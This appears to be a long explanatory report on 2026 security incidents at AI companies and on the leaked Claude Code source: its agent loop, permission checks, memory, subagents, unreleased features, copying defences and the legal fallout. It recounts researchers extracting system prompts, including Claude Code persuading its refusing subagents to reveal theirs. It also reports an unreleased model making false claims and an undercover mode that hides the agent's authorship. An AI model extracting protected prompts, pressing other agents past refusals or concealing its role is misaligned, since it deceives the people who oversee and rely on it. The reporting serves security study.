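As with storage links, a short expiry does little during the attack. A key that lasts an hour would leave enough time for the hypothetical 12-minute copy of Mistral's repositories described above. Malware still running on the machine may also be able to request a new key whenever the developer is signed in. Companies can tie keys to the device so that a stolen copy fails on another computer, but the malware could still misuse the keys from the infected machine.

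Expiry would not have helped much at OpenAI either. The researchers entered through a working account that was already connected to GitHub. They took about eight hours to get from the forum to the pull request, but they spent part of that time preparing and submitting a report, which an attacker wouldn't do.

### Updates and other companies' software

The cases at OpenAI and Mistral show that updating software too late or too early can be risky. The forum was vulnerable because it used an old version of a library, while the TanStack worm spread to people who installed a new one. Mistral's poisoned packages were online for only about three hours, so a rule to wait a day before installing new releases would have kept them out. However, the rule would also leave known flaws open for an extra day.

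Waiting a day to install ordinary releases but installing security fixes immediately would not have protected the forum, because libheif's developers had changed the faulty code the year before without describing the change as a security fix. Hacktron thought this might be why Debian, the operating system underneath Discourse, had not passed the change on. Debian published a security update for its newer version on 8 August, two weeks after the researchers got in.

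Discourse fixed the library within days and also began processing images in a sandbox, so that a malicious image should reach nothing else on the server. A sandbox can protect a service even from flaws that nobody has found yet, and is particularly useful for programs that open strangers' files.

Companies have less control over business software that a supplier runs. Anthropic could not have fixed its suppliers' code, but it decides what each supplier's program may read. Those limits were too loose to keep Cathedral away from Slack, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, they did keep it away from the source code. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, was therefore too pessimistic when he told TechRadar that a company's security is limited by its weakest supplier and that "no amount of in-house engineering changes that".

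A review of outside software should cover permissions as well as the supplier's reputation. For each program, the company needs to know who approved it, which systems it connects to, whether anyone still uses it and what an intruder could reach through it. A scheduling tool, for example, may need to see when employees are busy but not to read transcripts of their meetings.

The company should repeat the test after a supplier announces a fix. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, another security firm, praised Anthropic's response but wanted independent proof that the routes were closed. According to the published accounts, Anthropic relied on its suppliers' confirmation. Waiting for confirmation is better than turning the services back on at once, but a supplier may fix the flaw that Cathedral found and miss a similar one nearby.

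### OpenAI's security sprint

OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to one of Reuters' sources. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* reports that a quarter of the developers set aside only some of their time for it.

OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* reports that the sprint involved more than 250 people and covered over 100 areas of its services. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Codex then took on much of the routine work:

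1. Codex and the staff drew up a list of the company's systems and who was responsible for each.
2. AI agents collected possible flaws from new scans and old reports. They identified 37% of these as duplicates.
3. The agents tried to reproduce the flaws in isolated copies of the software, and succeeded for 19.5% of them. OpenAI put the rate of false alarms after this test at 0.81%.
4. Codex wrote the fixes and tested them, and people reviewed the important ones. OpenAI later had to undo 0.53% of the fixes.

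Follow-up checks showed that some fixes were in the code but not yet on all the machines that needed them, so a count of finished fixes can make a company look safer than it is. Something similar happened with libheif, whose developers had fixed the code long before the fix reached the forum.

The figures are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI and are hard to judge without the total number of flaws. They also mostly concern software mistakes. Former and current staff had complained about how much of the monorepo employees could read, and OpenAI doesn't say in this account whether it has reduced that access. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed its internal tools, such as the sandboxes in which researchers test new models, even though employees often modified them. OpenAI said it now reviews them regularly.

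In November, OpenAI announced another sprint and brought in the people who had broken into AI companies. Cathedral's researchers will join the sprint, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences*, and OpenAI will pay more than four times as much for reports of critical flaws. Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, wrote in *Partnering with OpenAI* that Hacktron will concentrate on connections with third-party services. That priority is sensible because both companies' break-ins involved such connections.

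### Whether tighter access slows research

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. Infobae argued similarly that securing Anthropic's sales software takes time away from its next model. Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had come away from meetings with the same impression of their managers. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and considers it a matter of national importance.

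None of these people gave a figure for the delay, but a rough calculation shows that it could be small. If 1,000 engineers each needed one extra repository a month and waited half a day for permission, they would lose 500 of about 20,000 working days, or 2.5%, and less if they could do other work while they waited. Automatic approval for ordinary code would reduce the loss further. The loss could be much larger if managers took a week to answer, or if engineers gave up asking and wrote the same code again.

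Some security work also benefits from broad access. OpenAI argues that defenders have an advantage over attackers because they can let AI agents read all their code. That supports giving the security team's agents access to the whole monorepo, but it doesn't require giving every engineer the same access. With that access, the agents would become an especially valuable target and would need the strictest controls.

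The effect on open discussion is harder to estimate. AI research grew out of universities, where people talk freely about unfinished work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of this culture to attract researchers and because chance conversations can lead to discoveries. Researchers can request access only to projects they have heard of, and the waiting time in the calculation above does not include the loss of these conversations.

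Others inside OpenAI thought the greater danger was that outsiders could gain access to its technology. In a 2023 memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI that year. According to Reuters' sources, some employees have become more worried about openness as AI has grown more capable.

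A company could restrict access to its code and still let all its staff read short descriptions of each project. This would work reasonably well for software, because a description of a harness is much less useful than the harness itself. It would work less well for research, where a few sentences may give away the idea. The company would have to decide which results to share widely, and the most useful ones to share would often do the most damage if they leaked.

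## What leaked code shows about an AI system's design

After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a widely used commercial harness, outsiders could see in detail how it turns a model's replies into actions, such as editing a file.

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a long study of the code, was published two weeks after the leak. It follows one request, "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts", through version 2.1.88. A test is a short program that checks whether other code works, and this one probably checks the login code.

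### One request, step by step

The center of Claude Code is a loop. This sketch shows the idea and is not Anthropic's code:

```python
while True:
    conversation = shorten_if_too_long(conversation)
    reply = ask_model(system_prompt, tools, conversation)
    conversation.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_requests:
        break  # only text, so the model has finished
    for request in reply.tool_requests:
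        if permitted(request):
            conversation.append(run(request))
        else:
            conversation.append(reason_for_refusal(request))
```

For the failing test, the loop might run like this:

1. The harness gathers what the model needs to read: the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, the state of the project's Git repository and the developer's request. It also adds instructions from files called `CLAUDE.md`, in which a team might write "always run the tests before finishing".
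2. The harness sends this text to the model on Anthropic's servers. The model replies with a request to run `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests.
3. The harness checks whether it may run the command. If no rule covers it, the harness normally asks the developer.
4. The harness runs the command and adds the output, including the error message, to the conversation.
5. The loop repeats. Over the next few rounds, the model asks to read the test, edit the faulty code and run the test again.
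6. The model replies with a short summary of the fix and no tool request, so the loop ends.

The model can use up to 54 built-in tools. Only 19 are always available. The rest depend on the settings and the user, and Anthropic's employees get some extra tools. When the model calls several tools at once, the harness can run them simultaneously if they only read files, but it runs tools that change something one at a time.

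The permission check has several layers. A rule that forbids an action always overrides a rule that allows it, even a more specific one. In auto mode, a separate model reviews requests that the rules don't settle. An optional sandbox limits which files and network addresses an approved command can reach. When the harness refuses a request, it returns the reason to the model, which can then try something else.

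Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests. Some of those requests are surely harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything has probably stopped reading carefully. This is a good reason to have layers of protection that don't depend on the user's attention.

The harness sends the `CLAUDE.md` instructions in the conversation, not in the system prompt. The model will usually follow them, but nothing forces it to. A team that never wants the agent to touch a certain folder should write a permission rule, which ordinary code enforces.

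Most of the program supports the loop. Liu and colleagues repeat an outside estimate that about 1.6% of the code is "AI decision logic", which would be roughly 8,000 of the 512,000 lines. VILA-Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, the study's project page, states this as fact. The figure depends heavily on what counts as decision logic, since a tool's description also affects what the model decides to do. But it seems right that decision logic is a small share of the code, because permission checks, error handling and the user interface take far more code than prompting a model for the next step.

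### Shortening the conversation

The model has no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time. The conversation has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. The window is 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for older Claude models and a million for the Claude 4.6 models. A long test log can take up much of the window.

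Liu and colleagues found five methods of saving space, which run in order from the mildest to the most drastic:

1. Replace very large tool outputs with a reference to them.
2. Remove some of the oldest parts of the conversation.
3. Compress individual tool results.
4. Show the model a summarized version of the conversation, while keeping the full version on disk.
5. Ask the model to write a summary of everything so far.

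*Inside Claude Code* describes only three stages. The two accounts may divide the same process differently. Three of the five methods are behind feature flags (switches developers use to turn parts of a program on or off), so some users may not get all five.

Any of these methods can lose important information. If the first test log contained a warning that seemed irrelevant, the summary may leave it out, and the model will no longer have it an hour later. Liu and colleagues note that users can't easily see what the harness has removed.

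### Memory and subagents

Claude Code also keeps notes between sessions. According to *Inside Claude Code*, a short index is always in the conversation and points to longer memory files, which the harness loads only when needed. Claude Code also stores transcripts of earlier sessions, which the agent can search. Liu and colleagues found that a model scans the memory files' headings and picks up to five files that seem relevant.

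All of these are ordinary text files, so a developer can read, correct or delete them. *Inside Claude Code* also said that the structure resolves all conflicts between the agent's memory and the actual state of a file, but reading the source can't establish that. For example, if a developer renamed a file after the agent made a note about it, only a test would show whether the agent notices.

For larger tasks, the model can hand work to a subagent, which is a second run of the same loop with its own conversation. To fix the login test, Claude might ask a subagent to find out how the login code is organized. The subagent could read 40 files and return one paragraph. The main conversation would then include that paragraph but not the files, so the main agent would find it hard to notice a mistake in the paragraph.

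Claude Code has up to six built-in types of subagent. One of them, Explore, searches the code but has no tools for editing it. Subagents save space in the main conversation but can use more tokens overall. Liu and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when they plan before acting.

*Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), an analysis that ties its findings to particular files, reported that much of the coordination between agents comes from a system prompt of about 258 lines. Ordinary code starts the workers and passes their results back. The prompt tells the coordinating model how to divide the work, and includes the line "Parallelism is your superpower." Anthropic can therefore change much of this behavior by editing the prompt's English text.

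### Features that were switched off

A source map can contain features that aren't in the program customers run. Suppose the company from the `price.ts` example writes a page for its partner price but isn't ready to show it:

```ts
if (feature("PARTNER_PRICE")) {
  showPartnerPrice();
}
```

For the public release, a developer sets `PARTNER_PRICE` to false. The bundler then deletes the middle line because that line can never run. The source map still contains the line because it holds the original file's text.

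Unreleased code shows what developers have tried, but not what the company has decided to sell. A stranger who finds this line knows that someone at the company wrote code for showing a partner price, but the feature might launch next week or be a forgotten experiment.

*Inside Claude Code* reported several features behind flags that were set to false in the public release. It described them as signs of work in progress that might appear in a future version, which is a reasonable guess. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* estimated how much of each part of the program had leaked and how much remained behind flags, giving about 85% for the main loop and 65% for the user interface. These percentages look more exact than they can be, because an outsider doesn't know how much code is missing.

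The best-known unreleased feature is Kairos, a background agent that stays on when the user isn't typing. Liu and colleagues explain that the harness sends the model a regular "tick" message, and the model's reply determines whether the agent acts or goes back to sleep. The agent acts more independently when the user is away from the terminal. Trend Micro reported a 15-second "blocking budget" per cycle, apparently a limit on how long the agent may hold up the user.

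How long an agent should sleep depends partly on cost. Anthropic's servers can cache recently processed text, by default for five minutes. According to VILA-Lab's page, reading text from the cache costs 10% of the normal price, while storing it costs 125%. Suppose that each read keeps the text cached for another five minutes. Once the conversation is cached, an agent that wakes every four minutes reads it 15 times an hour, which costs 15 × 10%, or 1.5 times the normal price of processing the conversation once. An agent that wakes every six minutes has to store the conversation again each of the 10 times it wakes, because the cache has expired. That costs 10 × 125%, or 12.5 times the normal price. Waking more often is much cheaper in this case, so a designer has to consider the cache as well as the user's needs.

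Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak* described Kairos as fully built and concluded that Anthropic had been working on it for some time. The second claim is probably true, but source code alone can't show that a feature is finished. Kairos depends on how well the model judges what is worth doing, which a reader can't test by looking at the loop. Liu and colleagues were more cautious, writing that they could not confirm Kairos was active in any public release.

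Another feature, autoDream, tidies the memory files. Trend Micro reported that a subagent does this while the user is idle, and *Inside Claude Code* added that it merges duplicates and removes contradictions. For example, if one note records that the project uses npm and a later one records a switch to Bun, autoDream should keep the later note. *Inside Claude Code* presents autoDream as part of Kairos, while Trend Micro lists it separately. The published descriptions cover what autoDream is meant to do but don't include how often it deletes the wrong note.

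The files also mentioned unreleased models. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 8 of a model called Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, up from 16.7% in an earlier version. The numbers don't support the paper's suggestion that Anthropic had tuned the newer version to jump to conclusions. Nobody outside the company knows what the test measured, and a developer might have recorded the result because it was a problem to fix before release.

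### Measures against copying

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A rival could record the messages between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers and use them to train its own model as a coding agent.

The leaked code contains two measures against using recordings of the model's output to train another model. *Claude Code Source Leak* reported that the harness can request "fake tools" from the server, which are descriptions of tools that don't exist. A model trained on the recordings might learn to call these tools. In the second measure, the server compresses the text the model writes between tool requests, so a recording contains less of the original.

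The setting's name, `anti_distillation`, makes its purpose clear. *Claude Code Source Leak* and Engineer's Codex both say that Claude Code sends the fake tools, but the first also notes that the measure was behind a feature flag. The code therefore shows that Anthropic could turn the measure on, but not how many customers' requests it affected. The part that makes the decoys runs on Anthropic's servers and was not in the leak. None of these analyses tested whether the decoys would spoil a rival's model.

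### Undercover mode

Trend Micro described Claude Code's undercover mode as a module that stops the agent from revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's employees use it on public projects. *Inside Claude Code* added that the agent can contribute to these projects without leaving its signature or any other sign that it took part.

The simplest explanation for this mode is that an agent that has read internal documents may mention them in a public message, and a company would want to prevent this. *Inside Claude Code* suggested that the mode might let Anthropic test advanced models or work with unannounced partners in secret, which is possible but not needed to explain it. *Claude Code's Entire Source Code Got Leaked via a Sourcemap in npm* called the mode's existence the funniest part of the leak.

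The missing signature is a more serious issue because the people who run a public project may want to know when AI wrote a contribution, for example because they review such code differently. Anthropic's staff could keep a codename secret without hiding AI's role from them. Any user can turn off Claude Code's signature in the settings, so this way of hiding the agent's work was not unique to Anthropic's staff.

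### How other coding agents compare

Several studies from 2026 let readers tell which parts of Claude Code are unusual. They obtained their material in different ways. Liu and colleagues used the leaked version and called it publicly available, although Anthropic had published it by mistake and withdrawn it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues compared the source code of eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* (2026), using what they called a "circulated" snapshot for Claude Code.

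Other researchers studied agents without using the leaked code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, studied 13 open-source agents and left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examined the documentation and code of five agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and derived a common architecture. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) covered Claude Code but relied on Anthropic's official documentation, which was enough to establish that Claude Code has all four elements the paper requires of a harness.

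Claude Code's basic design turned out to be common. Seven of the 13 agents Rombaut studied mainly use the same kind of loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Every agent in the study that lets the model work independently gives it ways to read, search, edit and run code. Rombaut's findings didn't draw on Claude Code, so a competitor didn't need the leak to learn how to build a harness.

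Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven agents they studied was built on a general-purpose agent framework, a ready-made library for this kind of program. None searched code with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They used ordinary text search and similar methods instead, so Claude Code had no secret, more advanced way to find code.

The agents differ more in how they prevent harmful actions. Liu and colleagues and Barbaste and colleagues describe these approaches:

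| Agent | Main protection |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Permission checks on each action, with an optional sandbox |
| Codex | Rules, a model that reviews requests, and a sandbox provided by the operating system |
| OpenHands and SWE-agent | A container, which separates the agent from the rest of the computer |
| Aider | Git, which lets the developer undo changes |
| OpenClaw | Limits on who can send the agent messages, with an optional sandbox |
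| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits on cost and number of steps |

The best choice depends on the job. Git can restore a file that Aider has ruined, but it can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that receives messages from services such as WhatsApp and Slack, so it makes sense to check who sent a message before checking what the agent does.

Agents also have no standard way to shorten the conversation. Rombaut found seven strategies among the 13 agents. Claude Code is distinctive for combining five methods, which may preserve more information than cutting off the oldest messages but is harder to understand and test.

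Barbaste and colleagues describe Mini-SWE-Agent as a harness of about 100 lines with a single tool that runs commands. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, were in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because developers reported their own results and used different models at different times. But it suggests that much of the code in a large harness is there for safety, cost and convenience rather than for solving programming problems.

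### How much was secret

Claude Code's system prompts were already easy to obtain before the leak. In January 2026, two months earlier, *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that researchers had asked Claude Code for its system prompt and received 6,973 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. Its subagents refused at first, but Claude Code persuaded them to reveal their own prompts when the researchers told it to try.

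Because a model can make up a convincing system prompt, the researchers checked the answers by comparing the Explore subagent's prompt with a version that other people had recovered from the npm package. The two differed in wording but scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning. VILA-Lab's page lists a public collection of Claude Code's prompts from more than 170 releases, which its maintainers update within minutes of each new release.

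Zheng and colleagues then tried an automated method on 41 models from various companies and reported success with all of them. For most of these models they had no original prompt to compare against, so they counted an attempt as successful if different questions produced similar answers. A model that always invented the same prompt would also pass this test. In separate tests with known prompts, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the copies by only 6%, so a company should expect any secret it puts in a system prompt to leak.

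Anthropic had also published a good deal about the harness itself. Its documentation covers permission modes, ways to change the system prompt, and hooks, which are a developer's own scripts that run at set points, such as before the agent uses a tool. Anthropic's public GitHub repository for Claude Code didn't contain the main program. *Claude Code Exposed* (2026) counted about 279 files there, mostly scripts and settings, and found none of the code for the loop, the tools or the permission system.

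OpenAI, by contrast, publishes the source of its Codex command-line tool under an open license. Codex competes directly with Claude Code, so OpenAI evidently believes that it gains more from outside users and contributors than it loses to rivals. A leading AI company can therefore sell access to its models without keeping the harness secret, though Anthropic might not gain from doing the same.

The leak revealed some things that were private and hard to guess, including the unreleased features, the details of how the parts fit together, and the developers' comments. One comment that Liu and colleagues quote gives the result of a January 2026 experiment on the fifth method of saving space, in which the model summarizes the conversation. When this step didn't reuse the main conversation's cache, the cache held nothing useful for 98% of the requests. This accounted for about 0.76% of everything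 Anthropic's servers stored in the cache.

A competitor could have run the same experiment, but would have needed many users and some time. It wouldn't have found the result in the compressed program, because the bundler removes comments.

### What competitors gained

The case for secrecy is strongest for details like these, which took time to discover and are easy to reuse. VILA-Lab argues on its page that the loop is easy to copy, but that the hooks, the review model, the shortening of conversations and the separation of subagents are not. Liu and colleagues add that as models become more alike, the harness will increasingly determine which product is better. If they are right, Anthropic lost part of its advantage in the leak.

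Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 versions of eight agents and found some evidence that rivals were paying close attention to Claude Code. Between those versions, Codex adopted Claude Code's exact names for hooks and added a tool for importing Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands added support for plugins written for Claude Code.

These changes came soon after the leak, but the timing isn't good evidence that the leak caused them. Customers use hooks and plugins, and Anthropic's documentation describes them, so a rival wouldn't need secret knowledge to copy their names. It would do so to let customers switch without rewriting everything. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether a rival had improved its error handling after reading Anthropic's.

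The system prompt may be worth less than companies assume. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which Lin and colleagues let software improve a simple harness. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and the tools, while changes to the system prompt alone did not help. This supports VILA-Lab's view that the code around the model matters, but it also means that a competitor can find improvements by experiment, without seeing anyone else's code.

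Anthropic can also protect its business in ways that don't depend on secrecy. Kim (2026), in *The Claude Code Source Leak*, recalled that Anthropic had sent legal threats to OpenCode, an open-source rival, ten days before the leak. OpenCode had let people use Claude's Opus models through their subscriptions, which cost less than paying for each use, and had to remove the feature. The leak didn't change Anthropic's control over who can use its models and at what price.

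Secrecy probably gave Anthropic a head start of some months on particular features that competitors could eventually have built themselves. That could still be worth a lot of money in a fast-moving market. Secrecy is most valuable for measures such as the fake tools, which work better if the people copying the model don't know about them.

### Attackers and outside reviewers

Attackers could also search the code for gaps in the permission checks. Liu and colleagues cite security research showing that Claude Code sometimes skipped part of its checking to avoid freezing. Such a weakness is easier to find by reading the source code than by trial and error.

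However, people had already been finding flaws without this leak. Liu and colleagues list four, three with official identifiers from 2025 and one identified in 2026. The 2026 flaw and one of the 2025 flaws involved code that could run before a user had decided whether to trust a project. The system's developers fixed all four within weeks of learning about them. The leak therefore mostly saved time for determined attackers, who could already do a lot without it.

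The leak also saved time for defenders, including people with no connection to Anthropic. Scientific American reported that outsiders found a list of word patterns used to detect when users are frustrated. Kim told the magazine that the signal does not affect the model's behavior and only helps the company see whether users are getting more annoyed. Without the source code, a customer could not easily have determined whether Claude Code was secretly judging users and changing its answers. Matching word patterns also costs almost nothing, whereas having a model assess every message would be expensive.

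Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, found the names of more than 120 other companies written into the program. It treats some better than others. For example, it neatly collapses the output of certain companies' tools on the screen but shows a competitor's as raw data. There may be innocent reasons for this, such as the tools' popularity, but companies that depend on Claude Code to reach developers have an interest in knowing about the difference.

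These checks apply to only one version, and Anthropic can change the program or its settings at any time. Outsiders also can't see what happens to a message once it reaches Anthropic's servers. An openly published harness such as Codex is better for such checks, because anyone can examine each new version without waiting for another leak. Open publication also gives defenders the same access as attackers from the start, whereas after a leak the company faces new scrutiny of code it had expected to keep private.

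### What the code does not contain

Claude Code's source contains the instructions for sending a conversation to Claude and handling the reply, but Claude generates that reply on Anthropic's servers.

The published analyses describe no model weights, training data or training code. The codename and error rates of an unreleased model reveal a little about Anthropic's research, but not how it trained the model or how someone else could reproduce it. Someone with all the leaked source code would still need to pay for access to Claude or connect the harness to another model. With a weaker model, the copied agent would have the same tools and permission checks but would be worse at tasks such as working out why a login test is failing.

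## What happens after code has leaked

Anthropic withdrew Claude Code version 2.1.88 from npm, which stopped new downloads but did not remove the copies people already had on their computers and on GitHub.

### How far the copies spread

GitHub displays two counts for each repository. A star is a bookmark, and a fork is a copy of the repository in another user's account, which takes a few clicks to make. Reports of the leak give very different numbers, partly because the counts rose so quickly:

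- Within hours of Shou's post on 31 March, the copies had more than 1,100 stars and 1,900 forks, according to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code Source Code Leaked Through npm Registry Misconfiguration*.
- By the time Anthropic removed the package, people had forked the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*. wshoffner.dev's *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It* gives 41,500 for about the same point.
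- In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks for one repository that was still online.

Popular projects usually have far more stars than forks. The nearly equal counts suggest that many people wanted a copy in case the original disappeared. Neither number measures how many people read the code or includes people who downloaded it without forking it.

According to wshoffner.dev, people also archived the code outside GitHub, on decentralized platforms that don't respond to removal requests. A reader commenting on *Claude Code Source Leak* claimed that even Anthropic's public repository held a copy, because somebody had opened a pull request to add the leaked files. This is plausible, since GitHub keeps the contents of a pull request after the owner rejects it.

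### The takedown that reached too far

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law under which a copyright owner can ask a website to remove infringing copies. The website has a strong reason to comply, because doing so protects it from liability for what its users upload. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* notes that a single claim can otherwise cost up to $150,000 in damages. The process works like this:

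1. The owner checks that the copy infringes its copyright and sends GitHub a sworn notice.
2. If the notice covers a whole repository, GitHub disables it promptly. If the notice covers only some of the files, the user gets about one business day to remove them.
3. The user can send a counter-notice disputing the claim. GitHub then restores the repository after 10 to 14 days unless the owner goes to court.

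No judge is involved unless the dispute gets to the end of the third step.

When GitHub disables a repository, it doesn't automatically disable the forks, because their owners may have changed them. Since GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), copyright owners have had to name each fork they want removed. However, GitHub may disable an entire network of more than 100 repositories if the copyright owner swears that, based on a representative sample, all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original.

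Anthropic's notice listed one repository and 96 forks but also made this broader claim, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts each repository as a notice, but a single notice caused all the removals.

The network included forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which doesn't contain the main program. Someone had probably posted the leaked code in a fork of that repository, and GitHub treats all forks with a common ancestor as one network. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer, Theo Browne, lost a fork whose only change was an edit to a skill (a set of instructions for the agent). Another developer's fork held only skills, examples and documentation.

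Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to the repository and 96 forks it had listed, according to Jenkins. These were about 1% of the repositories GitHub had disabled. Some of the other 8,000 may also have been copies of the leak.

Boris Cherny said that the wider takedown was "not intentional", and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. The DMCA penalizes people who knowingly make false claims, so if the mistake was honest, taking down forks that didn't infringe was probably not illegal, although Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, said it was. But Anthropic had sworn that most of the forks infringed, so it was responsible for checking a fair sample.

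Anthropic had handled a much smaller case more precisely a year earlier. In a note on a March 2025 notice, GitHub (2025) recorded that Anthropic had identified every known fork of a repository, and that GitHub had disabled the network of 15 repositories. A company can check 15 repositories by hand. When there are thousands of forks and more appear every minute, it has to choose between a short list that misses copies and a broad claim that affects the wrong people.

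One notice often affects many repositories. According to GitHub figures cited by Jenkins, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, an average of about 18 each. Anthropic's notice initially affected about a sixth as many repositories as all the 2025 notices combined.

### Whether the code is still a trade secret

Copyright covers the text of a program, while trade-secret law can also protect the methods in it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily work it out by fair means.

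Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. Anthropic could point out that it kept the source in a private repository, shipped only compressed code and withdrew the package quickly. An opponent would reply that Anthropic had made the same mistake in February 2025 and still had no check that prevented it.

Even if Anthropic won that argument, it would have to show that the information was still secret. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order against republishing a program for unlocking DVDs. People had posted the program all over the internet, and the court found little evidence that the information was still secret by the time the industry asked for the order. The Claude Code source spread at least as fast, so Anthropic would probably find it hard to claim that the leaked methods are still trade secrets.

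The law gives some protection after an accidental leak. A person can be liable for using a secret if they knew, or should have known, that they had received it by mistake. This applies only if they learned of the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by investing in a product based on the secret. A competitor that read about the leak in the news would struggle to claim it didn't know. The rule is most useful when only a few people have the material and the owner can warn them directly.

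Anything not in the package can still be a trade secret, including the server software that creates the fake tools. Employees and contractors are still bound by their confidentiality agreements.

Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies whose software is largely written by AI are relying more on trade secrets because their copyright is uncertain. Trade-secret law does not require a human author. The main weakness of this strategy is accidental publication, because trade-secret protection ends once the secret is widely known. Copyright survives publication, but it may not cover code that an AI wrote.

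### Rewrites in other languages

While others were copying the code, Sigrid Jin, a developer in Korea, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite its core in Python. Jin published the result as Claw-Code before sunrise on the day of the leak. Claw-Code reached 50,000 stars in about two hours, according to *Claude Code Source Leak*. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot (2026), Jin said the aim was to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

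Some people called this a clean-room rewrite. In a clean-room rewrite, one group studies the original program and describes what it does. A second group, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Any similarities should then come from the task, not from copying.

Jenkins mentions the best-known example, *Computer Associates v. Altai*. Altai discovered that an employee had copied about 30% of one of its programs from a competitor. It locked the competitor's code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the copied parts, which took about six months. In 1992, a federal appeals court agreed that the new version did not infringe.

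Claw-Code doesn't seem to have met this standard. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, describes it as an AI translation of the entire codebase. Jenkins quotes the project's disclaimer that its repository is "now" centered on Python rather than the leaked TypeScript, which suggests that the repository held the leaked code at first. If the same developer and AI read the original and wrote the new version, there was no separate second group that wrote the code without seeing the original. Two AI agents could in principle provide that separation, but only if the one writing the code had no access to the original.

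A translation can follow the original very closely. A Python version of `price.ts` might look like this:

```python
# Partner price, not announced yet
def monthly_fee(seats):
    partner_rate = 12
    return seats * partner_rate
```

A programmer who had never seen the file, and knew only that each seat costs 12, would be unlikely to choose the same names or write the same comment. They might write this:

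```python
def total(users):
    return 12 * users
```

Copyright would protect very little in such a short function, because there are few sensible ways to write it. In a program of almost 2,000 files, though, the developers make thousands of choices about how to divide the work and arrange the parts. A translation can keep those choices even if no line stays the same.

US copyright law gives the owner control over translations, so rewriting the code in Python may still infringe, although Orosz thought it "probably means copyright doesn't apply". But a rewrite doesn't infringe just because its author didn't use a clean room. Copyright doesn't cover ideas or methods, so Jin could lawfully build an agent that uses the same loop or the same way of shortening conversations. A court would have to compare the two programs and decide how much of Anthropic's expression was in the new one.

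Claw-Code's developers say independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in it. An audit that looked only for matching text would find little in a Python translation of TypeScript, even one that followed the original closely. Jenkins concluded in April that the claim was legally untested.

A later ruling helps Claw-Code only a little. On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Doe v. GitHub*, in which programmers complained that AI coding tools reproduced their code without the copyright notices. National Law Review's *New Code, Old Rules* explains that the court rejected this claim because, as the programmers had described them, the tools generated new works rather than retrieving stored ones. The court expressly left open whether AI-generated code can infringe copyright. The case also concerned what a model had learned in training, whereas someone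 who asks an AI to translate a program gives it the original.

### Who owns code that an AI wrote

US copyright law requires a human author, which may weaken Anthropic's copyright claim. Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and Cherny has said that it wrote all of Cherny's recent contributions.

The leading case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a computer scientist tried to register the copyright in a picture and named an AI system as its only author. The appeals court for Washington, D.C. ruled against him, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Jenkins also cites the US Copyright Office's policy of refusing protection when the AI system, rather than the person using it, determined the traditional elements of authorship. A prompt such as "add a button that cancels the request" leaves nearly all of those elements to the AI.

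Anthropic's best answer is that Claude Code has human authors too. Its engineers presumably planned the structure, chose between versions and edited some of the results. *Thaler* doesn't settle how much of this work is enough for copyright, because the applicant claimed no human contribution. If people wrote the remaining 10% of the code, they wrote about 50,000 lines. Freire thought copyright may well protect the code, but with significant caveats.

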